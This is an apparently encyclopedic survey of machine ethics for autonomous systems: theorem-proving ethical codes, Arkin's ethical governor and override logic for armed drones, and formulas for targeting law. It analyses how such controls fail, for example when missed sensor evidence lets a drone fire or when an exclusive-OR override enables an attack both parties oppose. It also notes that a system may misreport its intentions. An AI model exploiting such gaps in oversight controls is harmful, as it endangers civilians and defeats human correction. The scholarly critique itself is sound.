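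C4 also rules out heroism, since an agent that blocks the trolley with its own body uses a harm as a means. *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics* (Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler, 2019) describes a revised doctrine that lifts the ban when the agent knows that it alone will be harmed.

### Who chooses the code

In 2006 Bringsjord and colleagues left the choice of ethical code to human overseers and did not favor any ethical theory. A hospital could mix theories, with a utilitarian rule for doses of painkillers and fixed duties for mercy killing. Leaving the choice to overseers doesn't settle which humans should choose when doctors, managers and patients disagree. In the intensive care example, the choice of the code O* follows from the ranking of outcomes, so whoever ranks the outcomes in effect chooses the code.

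Govindarajulu and Bringsjord argue that the doctrine of double effect avoids such disputes, because people with many different ethical views judged dilemmas in line with it in experiments. However, they also cite an experiment by Malle and colleagues in which people judged such dilemmas differently when the agent was a robot. People's judgements of human agents may therefore be a poor guide to what they will accept from machines.

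Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021) make a more contentious choice themselves in *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More*, which proposes guns that lock when the calculus proves that firing would be wrong. Their code rests on the view that killing a person is wrong because it cuts off all of that person's future goals. They respond to the objection that the gun should simply enforce the law by saying that their logic can encode law alone, but that they want machines to act ethically even where local laws diverge wildly from "standard Occidental ethical theories". Designers, rather than legislators, would then decide what the gun permits. To stop hackers from removing the software, they propose building the ethical controls into unchangeable hardware, which would also make a mistaken code harder to correct.

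### When no proof arrives

If the prover reaches no verdict, the 2006 proposal requires the robot to suspend its behaviour and consult humans, who investigate with the help of the interactive system. This is a default-deny rule, and like any veto it can block an action that is needed. A robot that waits for its overseers before giving a painkiller delays the painkiller, which is one of the two wrongs in the paper's example.

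Bringsjord and colleagues estimated that a robot would need no more than about four million formulas, and argued that existing provers could search sets of that size fast enough. The trolley results are less encouraging, since reaching a verdict in the switch case took over two seconds with 39 axioms. The two are only loosely comparable, because the later calculus is much more expressive. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledge that no program can decide in every case whether a first-order proof exists, but they hope that libraries of common proof patterns will help, as similar techniques have in software verification.

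On an ordinary laptop without special tuning, the gun simulations took under one second to prove that an attacker's gun must lock and three seconds to prove that a police officer's gun must not. The system locks a gun when it has proved that firing is wrong and cannot prove that the doctrine of double effect overrides this. An officer's gun could therefore be locked until the system finds the second proof, and three seconds is a long delay in a shooting.

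The formulas for double effect also make an easily missed change to the burden of proof. The 2006 rule requires a proof of permission, Γ ⊢ ¬O(a, t, σ, ¬α). In the 2017 paper, F1 appears as Γ ⊬ ¬O(a, t, σ, ¬α), which has one negation too many, because it would allow an action only when it cannot be proved permissible. Removing the extra negation gives either the 2006 rule or Γ ⊬ O(a, t, σ, ¬α), which allows whatever the prover fails to prove forbidden. If the prover runs out of time, the first rule blocks the action and the second allows it. F3b clearly works like the second rule, so a bad intention that the prover fails to find counts as absent.

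The prover is also unverified. As of 2019, Govindarajulu and colleagues had not yet proved that its algorithm derives only what follows from the axioms and finds every proof that exists.

### Whether the axioms match the world

A proof of permissibility does not guarantee that an action is permissible if one of its premises is false. If the hospital's database wrongly records that a family has agreed to end life support, R1 can construct a valid proof that ending it is permissible. The argument for proof over testing therefore applies to only part of the system, since engineers must still test the sensors and records that supply the premises.

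The 2017 formalisation cannot express uncertainty, so the trolley either will hit the two people or will not. It also takes the value of each outcome as given, and its creators acknowledge arguments that such values would be very hard for a machine to learn. *Strength Factors* (2017) presents an uncertainty system for a logic in the same family.

The revised doctrine of 2019 restates several clauses in terms of the agent's beliefs. An action passes C1 if the agent believes that it is not forbidden, and C2 if the agent believes that it does enough good. This is a reasonable way to judge blame, since people also act on what they believe. It is a weaker safeguard, because a robot that is wrong about the facts can harm someone while complying with the doctrine.

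The hardest facts to obtain may be the agent's own intentions. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord imagine two self-driving cars that must each hit either a person or a dog. Both hit the dog, but the doctrine of double effect permits only one car's action, because the other car has learned to enjoy killing dogs. A KAoS enforcer would need only the attempted action, whereas this checker also needs the agent's goal, which a planner with an explicit goal can supply. They consider complete black boxes impossible to verify, and note that asking such a system about its intentions means relying on it to report them truthfully. They suggest adding the doctrine as a layer over any kind of system, including neural networks, but only if the system exposes its intentions and prohibitions.

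### What a contradictory code permits

If the axioms contradict each other, a robot that needs a proof of permission before it acts can prove that any action is permissible, as in deontic explosion.

This can happen without careless drafting. Bringsjord and colleagues discuss a puzzle that Roderick Chisholm published in 1963, here in terms of a surgeon called Jones. Let s stand for "Jones performs the operation" and t for "Jones tells the patient that he will". Four statements seem compatible:

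1. O s: Jones ought to operate.
2. O(s → t): it ought to be that if he operates, he tells the patient.
3. ¬s → O ¬t: if he does not operate, he ought not to tell the patient that he will.
4. ¬s: he does not operate.

In Standard Deontic Logic, statement 2 implies O s → O t, which with statement 1 gives O t. Statements 3 and 4 give O ¬t, and the logic does not allow both duties at once. Without statement 4 there is no contradiction, so the code could pass a check before deployment and produce a contradiction only after a person broke a duty.

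Benzmüller and colleagues reproduced the problem with data-protection rules. A company must process personal data lawfully and must erase any data it has processed unlawfully. A separate agreement requires it to keep data it has processed lawfully. The researchers encoded these rules in Standard Deontic Logic, along with the fact that the company had processed one person's data unlawfully. A theorem prover then derived duties to erase the data, to keep the data, and to kill someone called Mary.

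They removed the contradiction by switching to a logic with conditional duties. O(ψ/φ), "ψ is obligatory given φ", is true when ψ holds in all the best situations in which φ holds. The duty to keep the data now applies when processing is lawful and the duty to erase it applies when it is not, so the two no longer conflict. The switch also removed the duty to kill Mary. In 2006 Bringsjord and colleagues acknowledged the puzzle as an open challenge and were working on logics that handle it. The duty operator in the later calculus takes a condition, which according to Govindarajulu and Bringsjord blocks the standard contradictions of this kind.

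Conditional duties do not help when an agent's information is contradictory, for instance when one sensor reports a patient awake and another asleep. In the 2017 event calculus, an agent believes everything that follows from its beliefs, so an agent with contradictory beliefs believes every statement, including that its action is not forbidden. That belief satisfies the 2019 version of C1.

Benzmüller and colleagues check consistency with model finders, programs that look for a possible situation in which all the axioms are true. Finding one proves that the axioms are consistent, but new facts can undo that result, so a robot would have to repeat the check as its information changes. The two burdens of proof also fail differently here:

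| Rule | Prover finds nothing in time | Prover finds a contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| Act only with a proof of permission | Blocks the action | Allows every action |
| Act unless there is a proof of prohibition | Allows the action | Blocks every action |

A designer could combine the rules so that the robot acts only if the prover finds a proof that the action is permitted and no proof that it is prohibited. Contradictory axioms would then block the action, provided the prover has enough time to find both proofs.

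## The ethical governor for armed robots

Searching for a proof can take seconds, which may be too long for an armed drone. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, designed a simpler check for such machines, called the ethical governor. It tests each proposed lethal action against a set of yes-or-no conditions from the laws of war and the rules of engagement, then looks for a way to carry out the attack with acceptable harm to civilians. If either step fails, the robot does not fire. Arkin built a prototype with Patrick Ulam, Brittany Duncan and others in a three-year project for the US Army Research Office that began in 2006.

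Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2012), in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, argue that ordinary predicate logic is enough for the governor, because the laws of war and the rules of engagement state fairly clearly what they require and forbid. They would reserve deontic logic, which the 2006 method of Bringsjord and colleagues depends on, for areas such as health care. The prototype uses the even simpler propositional logic, which only combines whole statements with "and", "or" and "not". It uses "prohibition" and "obligation" only as labels on its rules and draws no inferences about duties. This avoids deontic explosion, but the program also cannot detect when two of its rules contradict each other.

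### Between the controller and the weapons

The robot's controller has a deliberative part, which plans the mission, and a reactive part, which quickly turns sensor readings into proposed behaviour. The governor receives each proposed response ρ, such as an attack on a convoy, before it reaches the actuators, which move the robot and release its weapons. Arkin and colleagues describe the governor as largely a bolt-on component and named it after the device James Watt used to keep a steam engine within safe limits.

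The governor must ensure that the robot never performs a lethal response in the set P_l-unethical. It replaces any such response with the null response ø, which involves no lethal force, or with an acceptable alternative. The planner and the human operator then receive notice of the rule the response would have broken, so that the planner can look for another course of action.

In the OASIS model's terms, the governor contains both a decision point and an enforcement point. Its constraint interpreter evaluates the rules, and its lethality permitter passes or suppresses the response. Schneider's condition applies here too, since the rules could not stop a weapon command that reached the actuators without passing through the permitter.

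### How the governor stores a rule

The team calls each rule a constraint and stores it as a record. The prototype's rule about cultural property looks like this:

| Field | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Prohibition or obligation | Prohibition |
| Origin | Where the rule comes from | Laws of war |
| Active | Whether the rule applies on this mission | Active |
| Brief description | A label for people | Cultural proximity prohibition |
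| Full description | The legal rule in words | Do not attack cultural property, such as buildings for religion, art or science |
| Logical form | The condition that the program evaluates | TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark |

Another field assigns the rule to a class, such as discrimination or proportionality, so that the governor can work through the rules in order. The descriptions are there only to explain a decision to the operator.

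The logical form does not fully translate the description, because the legal rule protects the building, while the formula protects anyone standing near it and leaves the meaning of "near" to the part of the program that produces the evidence. Whoever writes a constraint therefore makes legal choices. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009) recognise this in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* and assign great responsibility to the people who write rules of engagement for such robots and to those who translate the rules into code.

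The governor keeps constraints in two databases. Long-term memory holds the laws of war, which apply on every mission, and two people must authorise any change to it. Short-term memory holds the rules of engagement for the current mission, including every obligation to use force. Before each decision, the governor retrieves all active constraints from both.

### Four tests before firing

The governor evaluates the formulas using facts from a module called the evidence generator. This module converts data from the robot's sensors, the mission plan and outside intelligence into statements such as "target within kill zone". It posts these on a shared list, the evidence blackboard, where the constraint interpreter reads them. The governor rebuilds the list each time the controller proposes a response.

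The procedure runs only while the robot has authorisation to use lethal force, the attack has a military purpose, and a human has accepted responsibility. It then applies four tests in order:

1. **Discrimination.** The perception system assigns the target to a class, such as "combatant", with a certainty λ. This must reach a threshold τ that the mission's planners set in advance.
2. **Prohibitions.** Every active prohibition must be false.
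3. **Obligations.** At least one active obligation must be true.
4. **Proportionality.** A search must find a weapon and a release position that cause acceptable harm.

With F₁ … Fₘ for the active prohibitions and O₁ … Oₙ for the active obligations, the robot may fire only if

(λ ≥ τ) ∧ ¬F₁ ∧ … ∧ ¬Fₘ ∧ (O₁ ∨ … ∨ Oₙ) ∧ (the search succeeds).

If a prohibition applies because the target has surrendered or is wounded, the robot asks friendly forces to take the person prisoner. If another prohibition applies, the robot reports the problem and replans.

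Arkin and colleagues require every lethal action to be obligatory under the mission's rules, as well as permitted. This requirement is unusual, since a soldier may normally attack a lawful target without an order to attack that particular one. Their main reason is accountability, because each attack then traces back to an instruction that one human wrote and another accepted.

An obligation in this system is a necessary condition for firing, unlike the obligations discussed so far, which require an agent to act. The governor reacts only to attacks that the controller proposes, so if the controller never proposes one, the obligation goes unfulfilled and nothing happens. This suits a veto and amounts to default deny, since a robot with no obligations in memory cannot fire. Conflicts are easy to settle because any prohibition that evaluates to true outweighs every obligation, as under XACML's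 "deny-overrides".

### The search for a proportionate attack

The fourth test draws on the principle of double intention, which the philosopher Michael Walzer proposed as a stricter version of double effect. It requires the attacker to try to reduce civilian deaths as well as to avoid intending them.

The search starts with the weapon that is most effective against the target and checks every release position from which that weapon would neutralise it. It discards positions that would break a prohibition, for instance by damaging a hospital. For the rest, it estimates "carnage" (structural damage and civilian, friendly and enemy casualties) and keeps the position with the least. If that harm is too great for the importance of the target, or if every position breaks a prohibition, the search moves to a less effective weapon. When no weapons remain, the search fails and the robot holds fire.

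The prototype decides how much harm is too great by looking it up in a table, instead of computing a ratio of harm to military advantage. Each target has a level of military necessity from 1 (low) to 5 (high):

| Military necessity of the target | Most collateral damage that the governor accepts |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 or 4 | Medium |
| 5 | High |

At level 5 the table sets no limit, so only the prohibitions and the supply of suitable weapons can stop an attack. The weapons had made-up characteristics as well. Against a convoy of two to four vehicles they were:

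| Weapon | Chance of neutralising the convoy | Radius of harm to civilians | Radius of structural damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain gun | 2% | 1 ft | 0.5 ft |
| Hellfire missile | 20% | 20 ft | 10 ft |
| GBU-12 guided bomb | 90% | 2,000 ft | 500 ft |

Arkin's team describes both the weapon figures and the necessity table as hypothetical.

### A funeral and a convoy

The team tested the governor in MissionLab, its own software for planning and simulating robot missions. A simulated drone with four Hellfire missiles and two GBU-12 bombs flew a fixed route over two kill zones, the areas where its orders allowed it to attack. The targets had a necessity level of 2. The team set the controller to attack every enemy unit it recognised so that the governor would have to act.

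In the first kill zone, the drone found a group of enemy soldiers at a funeral. The scene is loosely based on a 2006 event in which the US military declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a burial. The controller proposed an attack. The evidence generator posted four statements: the target was in the kill zone, it was discriminated, it was a muster of soldiers, and it was close to a cultural landmark, the cemetery. The second and fourth statements together made the cultural property rule true, so the interpreter signalled the lethality permitter to suppress the attack. The planner received the name of the rule, which it could report to a commander. The governor never reached the proportionality search, so the number of soldiers did not affect the decision.

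In the other kill zone, the drone found an enemy convoy with a hospital to its west, a crowded apartment building to its north and a parked taxi to its south. No prohibition forbade attacking the convoy, and the obligation "Enemy convoys must be engaged" was true, so the search began with the GBU-12. It rejected a release position that would have damaged the hospital, because that would have broken a prohibition. It also rejected positions that would have damaged the apartment building, because the harm would have been too great for the target's necessity. The search then found a position that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi. The table allows low collateral damage at level 2, so the governor let the drone drop the bomb.

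This example exposes a weakness in the published algorithm, which tries the most effective weapon first and returns the first one with an acceptable result. By the team's figures, a Hellfire missile harms civilians only within 20 feet and might have spared the taxi, but would have had a much smaller chance of stopping the convoy. Once the bomb passes, the program never compares it with the missile. It minimises harm only over the positions for one weapon, which does not satisfy double intention or the legal duty to choose means that reduce civilian harm.

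The demonstrations show that the governor applies its rules as its designers intended, but they don't provide an error rate. The designers chose both scenes, and in both the drone correctly identified the target and its surroundings, so the tests could not show how the governor performs when it receives incorrect information.

### When the sensors miss something

Suppose the cemetery is missing from the drone's map and snow covers the graves. The soldiers, the kill zone and the rules are the same as before:

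| Step | Cemetery detected | Cemetery missed |
|---|---|---|
| Target discriminated | True | True |
| Target near a cultural landmark | True | No such statement |
| Cultural property prohibition | True | False |
| Obligation to attack musters | Not evaluated | True |
| Outcome | Attack suppressed | Search for a weapon begins |

The prohibition applies only if two statements are both true, and a statement missing from the blackboard does not count as true. If the blackboard has no evidence of a cemetery, the governor therefore acts as if there were none. The drone then fires if the search finds little collateral damage. A missed taxi has a similar effect, because the estimate of carnage leaves out its passengers.

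At some steps, missing evidence prevents the drone from firing. The attack stops if the drone cannot identify the target, because λ then stays below the threshold, or if no obligation is demonstrably true. These tests resemble the rule that a robot may act only with proof that the action is permitted, whereas the prohibitions resemble the weaker rule that it may act unless there is proof that the action is forbidden. The governor applies all the laws of war in this weaker way, except for the check on the target's identity.

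KAoS, by contrast, assumes a prohibition applies when it lacks the relevant fact. The governor could do the same by requiring an explicit statement that the robot has searched the area and found no protected site. The drawback is that a drone would fire much less often, because it can rarely be sure that nothing protected is nearby.

### Can a robot recognise a combatant?

The governor depends most on its first test. Arkin's team described a major assumption of the research: that robots can discriminate targets accurately despite the fog of war and measure their own uncertainty. In 2012, Arkin and colleagues wrote that this was beyond the state of the art in most situations, but they expected machines to eventually surpass humans at it.

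A certainty threshold is reliable only if the certainty figure is accurate. Suppose a classifier recognises 95% of fighters and mistakes 5% of civilians for fighters. In a market with 20 fighters and 980 civilians, it would flag 19 fighters and 49 civilians. If the certainty figure ignores how many civilians are present, the robot could be 95% certain of each target while most of its targets are civilians.

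Noel Sharkey, a professor of robotics at the University of Sheffield, called for a ban on lethal targeting by autonomous robots. Sharkey (2012), in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, describes three obstacles to distinguishing combatants from civilians. A robot's sensors may detect that something is human but not much else. Programmers have no definition of a civilian they could turn into code, because the 1977 Additional Protocol defines a civilian as someone who is not a combatant, and the 1949 Geneva Convention relies on common sense. Even with perfect sensors, a machine would lack the common-sense reasoning to interpret what it detects. His example is the Israeli Harpy, a weapon that dives at radar signals it does not recognise as friendly and cannot distinguish radar on an anti-aircraft station from radar on a school roof.

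Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) describes the difficulty as one of judging people's intentions. In recent wars fighters have often worn no uniform, so soldiers have to recognise them by what they do. Human Rights Watch gives the example of a frightened mother who runs towards a soldier, shouting at her two children to stop playing with toy guns. A human soldier could understand the scene, while a robot might register one person running at it and two armed individuals. Human Rights Watch concluded that such weapons could not comply with the law even with Arkin's governor, and that governments should halt development before humans are removed from the decision entirely.

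These objections don't show that the governor reasons badly from its inputs. Sharkey calls it a "back-end system", meaning that it relies on information from other systems that nobody has yet built. The prototype evaluated its rules with a small logic interpreter written in Lisp, so he is not quite right that it has no inference engine. But the interpreter only combines statements it receives and can't work out that a child is holding a toy, so his main point stands.

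How much of the objection still holds depends on technical progress since 2012, and the part about perception is the most open to change. Better cameras do less to answer the argument about definitions, because whether someone is taking part in hostilities is partly a legal judgement. In *Robots and respect*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow agrees with the suggestion that restricting such weapons to narrow domains may partly solve the problem by making it much easier to tell legitimate targets from others.

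### Who weighs the harm?

Sharkey separates two problems of proportionality. The easy one is choosing and aiming a weapon to limit the damage, and the US military already had software for this. The hard one is deciding whether to attack at all, given the likely deaths and the military advantage. In his example, better software might cut the number of children killed in a strike near a school from 200 to 50, but that wouldn't show that anyone should have ordered the strike.

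The governor's search addresses the easy problem. It also gives an answer to the hard one, because the governor blocks any attack that the table rules out. But the people who filled in the table and assigned the target a necessity of 2 made the judgement, and the program only looks it up. Although this is more defensible than leaving the judgement to a machine, it means that people make it before the mission, without seeing the street in question.

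Human Rights Watch gives the example of an aircraft that finds an enemy leader in a city. Cars come and go, a school bus may appear, and the value of killing the leader may change from one moment of the conflict to the next. The governor evaluates the evidence again for each proposed attack, so it can respond to the bus if it detects the bus. But it receives the leader's value as a number and can't revise it. International courts ask what a reasonable, well-informed person in the attacker's position would have expected, and a number that someone set days earlier may not match that expectation.

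### Better than soldiers

Arkin's standard for armed robots is whether they would obey the laws of war better than human soldiers do, not whether they would be flawless. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, he argues that they might. A robot need not protect itself, so when it is unsure who someone is, it can wait, and it could move closer to find out. It has no anger or fear, and it could combine information from many sensors faster than a person can. It would also be free of "scenario fulfilment", the habit of fitting new information to an existing belief under stress, which may have contributed to the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

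To compare robots with human soldiers, Arkin relies on a 2006 survey by the US Army Surgeon General's office of soldiers and marines who served in Iraq. About 10% reported mistreating civilians, by damaging property needlessly or by hitting or kicking someone. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that noncombatants deserve dignity and respect. Soldiers and marines with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to mistreat civilians as those with low levels.

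The survey supports the claim that soldiers break rules they know, and a program without anger would avoid abuse caused by anger. But the survey doesn't show how often soldiers mistake civilians for fighters, and robots looked weakest at telling the two apart. To test Arkin's hypothesis, researchers would have to compare the mistakes of people and machines in the same situations. Arkin listed discrimination among the "daunting problems" that remained and wrote that it was too early to tell whether the work would succeed.

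*Robots and respect* objects on moral grounds that Arkin's standard relies on a controversial, essentially consequentialist framework, one that judges actions by their results. Someone who thinks that an attacker owes something to each person under attack could reject autonomous weapons even if they reduced the total number of civilian deaths. Better data would not settle this dispute, because it is about what matters morally.

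Public opinion seems cautious. Arkin's project began with an online survey of robotics researchers, military personnel, policymakers and members of the public. *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009) reports that 56% of respondents found it unacceptable for an autonomous robot to take human life in either open warfare or covert operations. The respondents were typically well-educated American or Western European men in their twenties and thirties with a positive attitude to robots, so they do not represent the public. A broader sample might have been more hostile to such robots.

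### The responsibility advisor

Another component, the responsibility advisor, deals with the people around the governor. Before a mission it takes the operator through five steps:

1. The operator enters a name, a military identification number and the date of the latest training, and a server checks them.
2. The operator selects a mission from a list that a commander has approved.
3. The advisor shows each obligation to use force in plain language, with relevant news reports and laws, and the operator accepts the obligations one by one.
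4. It shows any prohibition that has changed since the operator's training, again for acceptance.
5. The operator types his or her name to accept responsibility for the mission.

The advisor then passes the obligations and prohibitions to the governor. According to Arkin and colleagues, the explanations must make clear how the system establishes military necessity, determines that someone is a combatant, and chooses a proportionate response.

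The team tested the advisor by having an experimenter play an inexperienced user and prepare two missions. In the funeral mission, the advisor correctly displayed the obligation to attack enemy groups and the ban on attacks near cultural property. The other mission was based on a video of an Apache helicopter crew who wounded a man and then killed him on instruction. There, the advisor displayed the user's duties towards prisoners and the wounded. These tests show that the advisor can display the right text, but not that operators understand it or behave differently. The team planned experiments to find out whether advised users comply with the law more often than others.

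The advisor is partly a reply to Sparrow's argument that nobody can fairly be blamed for a war crime committed by an autonomous robot. Arkin and colleagues answer that people can explicitly accept responsibility before they deploy the robot, though they say it would be naive to think the advisor solves every such problem. They also do not let the ethical components use machine learning during a mission, so that operators can know the rules in advance. Sharkey objects that blaming the commander would be unfair if the fault lay with the programmer, the manufacturer or the officials who chose to deploy the machine.

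The snow-covered cemetery case illustrates the dispute. The operator read and accepted every rule, and the rules were all correct. The attack happened because a sensor missed something, which the operator could not have predicted. The signature identifies a person to hold responsible, who may not be at fault.

### Overriding the governor

The governor's verdict sets a variable called Permission-to-Fire, and the operator can reverse it. Arkin and colleagues combine the two inputs with an exclusive OR, which is true when exactly one input is true:

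| Governor's verdict | Operator's override | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do not fire | No | Cannot fire |
| Do not fire | Yes | Can fire |
| Fire | No | Can fire |
| Fire | Yes | Cannot fire |

One operator can override the system to stop an attack, immediately and without giving a reason. Forcing an attack the governor forbids should take two authorised people, ideally the operator and an immediate superior. The operator must first read and tick off an explanation of each rule the attack would break. The system then reports the override to higher authorities and legal counsel. The robot loses its autonomous status and becomes an extension of the soldiers who control it, and they take full responsibility.

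The reason for allowing forced attacks is Walzer's idea that leaders may have to break the laws of war in the face of "imminent catastrophe". Arkin and colleagues still generally advise against them and suggest that it may be wise to leave the feature out, so that the system can err only by not firing. Leaving it out is safer if the governor's mistakes are mostly unnecessary refusals. It does not protect against a false identification that the governor has accepted. In that case, the operator needs the stop button and enough time to use it.

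The exclusive OR carries a risk of its own. Suppose that the governor permits an attack and the operator, seeing a school bus in the distance, presses the button to stop it. The result is "cannot fire". A moment later the bus comes closer and the governor also withdraws its permission. If the override is still on, the inputs are now "do not fire" and "yes", and the result is "can fire", although both the operator and the governor object. The software would have to clear the override whenever the verdict changes. Separate controls would be safer, with a rule such as

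Permission = ¬stop ∧ (governor ∨ force),

under which the stop button always wins.

### After a mistake

Since the governor can be wrong, Arkin's team added an "ethical adaptor", which restricts the robot after unexpected harm. After each attack, the adaptor compares the actual damage with the governor's estimate. If the damage exceeds the estimate by more than a set margin, the adaptor increases a number that the team calls guilt, though Arkin and colleagues stress that the robot does not feel anything. The increase is

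Guilt = a(β − θ),

where β is a weighted total of the harm, θ is a threshold for the robot, and a is a factor between 0 and 1 that is lower for more important missions. As guilt accumulates, the adaptor disables weapons, starting with the most destructive. At the maximum, the robot can no longer fire and can serve only in roles such as reconnaissance, unless an operator overrides the restriction.

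In one simulation the drone dropped a guided bomb after the governor had predicted no harm to civilians. Ground forces then found two dead civilians, and a nearby building was badly damaged. The two deaths contributed 2 points, the error in predicting casualties 50, and the error in predicting damage 25. Multiplying the total by a = 0.75 gave an increase of about 58 before any threshold or adjustment, on a scale where 100 disables every weapon. Arkin's team chose the weights arbitrarily for the demonstration.

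With these weights, the adaptor responds much more to unexpected harm than to death itself. If the taxi's passengers died as the governor predicted, the adaptor would not react at all. This is a reasonable way to detect faulty estimates, but "guilt" is a misleading word for it. The adaptor also depends on someone discovering the harm. If a drone destroys a funeral it never recognised, it may record no error unless ground forces or an operator report one.

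Sharkey objects to describing robots with words such as "ethical" and "humane" because they encourage people to credit machines with abilities they lack. He compares the robots to a thermostat that the authorities force a negligent care home to install. The thermostat keeps the residents warm, but the moral decision belongs to the people who required it. Arkin's own comparison with Watt's steam engine fits this view quite well.

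### Whether it left the laboratory

All the tests listed in Arkin's 2009 final report to the Army took place in MissionLab. Arkin and colleagues call their work a proof of concept and say the constraints are not meant for the battlefield in their current form.

Paul Hyman reported in Communications of the ACM, a magazine for computer scientists, that the project's grant was $300,000 over three years, far less than Arkin's earlier grants from the Defense Department. Hyman could not find out whether the department intended to use the system. Arkin told him that researchers hand in a finished project and "get little or no feedback".

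In 2017 Arkin still described the governor as a prototype. In a collection of papers from the UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2017), he estimated that such ethical software was probably "a decade or two away" from possible use in combat. By then his laboratory had adapted the design for a small robot that helps people with Parkinson's disease and their carers. In that robot, the governor is meant to step in when a conversation goes wrong.

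## The law of targeting written as formulas

The ethical governor decides how much civilian harm is acceptable by looking up the target's importance in a table that its designers made up. Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, three researchers in the Netherlands, tried to write the legal tests themselves as formulas. Their *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices* (2022) describes a hypothetical targeting system that applies every legal test a commander has to apply. Many lawyers doubt that any program could handle distinction or proportionality, and the researchers wanted to show that a programmer could at least write the tests down. They built no weapon and took no position on whether engineers could build every part. *Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law* (Zurek, Kwik and van Engers, 2023) revises the formulas and describes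 the system's modules in more detail.

The design gives the machine all of a commander's functions so that it covers every test. A real device might need only one or two of the modules. For example, a drone could choose the least harmful way to carry out the attack while a commander makes all the other judgements.

### The tests in the order of an attack

The model follows the targeting cycle, the sequence of steps that American and NATO commanders work through for an attack. Kwik and colleagues assigned each legal test to a step:

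| Step | What the commander does | Legal tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Goal analysis | Works out what the operation should achieve | None |
| 2. Target analysis | Identifies possible targets and estimates the advantage and harm of attacking each | Distinction; choice of the least harmful among similar targets |
| 3. Capability analysis | Compares weapons and ways of using them | Proportionality; minimisation of harm; exclusion of illegal weapons |
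| 4. Capability assignment | Matches weapons to targets and issues the order | The earlier tests again, in more detail; a warning to civilians, where this would not compromise the attack |
| 5. Execution | Carries out the attack | The same tests until the attack becomes irrevocable; cancellation if an assumption no longer holds |
| 6. Assessment | Records the effects and reviews the goals | The duty to prevent and punish violations |

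The first step, setting the goals, has no legal test, but it affects the later steps because the goals determine how much advantage an attack brings. Destroying a bridge brings a large advantage if the aim is to cut off a retreating army and very little if the army has already crossed. The attack becomes irrevocable when, for instance, a sniper pulls the trigger or a crew launches a missile that nobody can recall.

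The model assesses attacks rather than weapons. Kwik and colleagues give the example of the Scud, an inaccurate missile that Iraq fired at Israeli cities during the Gulf War, drawing broad condemnation. The same missile could pass a legal review if its owner used it only where there were no civilians. A system could skip the proportionality and minimisation tests there, since there would be no civilian harm to weigh.

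### Learned estimates and explicit rules

The system has two parts. The "cognitive" part lists the available options, each a combination of a target, a weapon, its ammunition and a method of delivery. It then predicts what each option would cause and scores the results. The "reasoning" part applies the legal tests to those scores.

Kwik and colleagues would allow neural networks in the cognitive part but not in the reasoning part. Under the law, someone must be able to establish afterwards why an attack went ahead, so the legal tests must be explicit. The law sets no rigid standard for how a commander estimates harm or advantage, and commanders themselves cannot explain their estimates in detail. This division is sensible, and it adds something the governor lacked, since Arkin's team assumed that statements such as "target discriminated" would come from elsewhere. Kwik and colleagues still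 assume a working module for distinction. They think it will soon be feasible to tell military aircraft from civilian aircraft, but they concede that recognising whether a person is taking part in hostilities is much harder.

To compare harm with advantage, the program needs both as numbers. Zurek and colleagues derive them from "values", abstract goods that a result can satisfy to different degrees. The two main values are military advantage and the well-being of civilians, which includes their lives, health, possessions and infrastructure. Military advantage combines narrower values such as ground gained and disruption of the enemy. The program represents the commander's goals as minimum levels for some of these values.

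The scores can come from a formula that uses the weapon's characteristics and the numbers of soldiers, civilians and buildings. Alternatively, people can label many imagined results with numbers, and a learning algorithm can then predict the scores of new results. Since nobody knows in advance what an attack will do, the program averages over the possible results r of an option d in a situation s:

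ev(v, d) = Σ_r p(r | s, d) · v(r)

Here v(r) is the degree to which a result satisfies the value v, and p(r | s, d) is the result's probability. If an attack has an 80% chance of destroying a bridge, and destroying it is worth 100, the expected advantage is 80.

The program considers only results that have a "reasonable chance" of happening, meaning a probability above some threshold t. The choice of t can change the expected death toll of an attack. For example, a 1% chance of setting off an ammunition store and killing 500 people adds five expected deaths, but the program ignores them if t is 2%.

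### The three formulas

The 2022 formulas use MA(x) for the military advantage of an option x and IH(x) for its incidental harm, the harm to civilians and their property. The first covers Article 57(3) of Additional Protocol I, which says that when several targets offer a similar military advantage, the attacker must choose the one expected to endanger civilians least:

(1) For all options x and y: if MA(x) ≈ MA(y) and IH(x) < IH(y), select x; else select y.

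The second covers proportionality, with p as the highest acceptable ratio of harm to advantage:

(2) If IH(x) / MA(x) ≤ p, then x is legal; else x is illegal.

The third covers the duty to minimise harm:

(3) If IH(y) / MA(y) < IH(x) / MA(x) for every other option x, select y.

Formula 1 works when the advantages are similar. Between two fuel depots with advantages of 100 and 98 and harms of 30 and 10, it selects the second. It fails when the advantages are not similar. Suppose x has an advantage of 100 and a harm of 10, while y has an advantage of 20 and a harm of 15. The condition is false because the advantages are not similar, so the "else" branch selects y, which is worse on both counts. The formula applies to all pairs, so it also selects x when the two options are swapped, and the program receives both instructions. The legal rule doesn't cover targets of different importance, so the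 formula should leave both options open.

Formulas 2 and 3 give these results when p is 0.5:

| Option | Advantage | Harm | Harm ÷ advantage | Legal under formula 2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 30 | 0.30 | Yes |
| B | 20 | 8 | 0.40 | Yes |
| C | 40 | 24 | 0.60 | No |

Formula 3 then selects A, the most harmful of the three options, although the rule is about minimising harm. A does almost four times as much harm as B.

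Kwik and colleagues use the ratio because the Protocol requires only feasible precautions, and commanders may consider the success of the operation when they decide what is feasible. If a precaution sacrifices too much advantage, they may choose an option that better balances advantage and civilian harm. But formula 3 turns this permission into a requirement, so a commander who lawfully prefers B in order to spare civilians fails the test. The formula also compares options that may have different targets, whereas the duty to minimise harm concerns the means and methods of an attack. If A and B are different targets, Article 57(3) does not determine the choice between them either, because their advantages are not similar.

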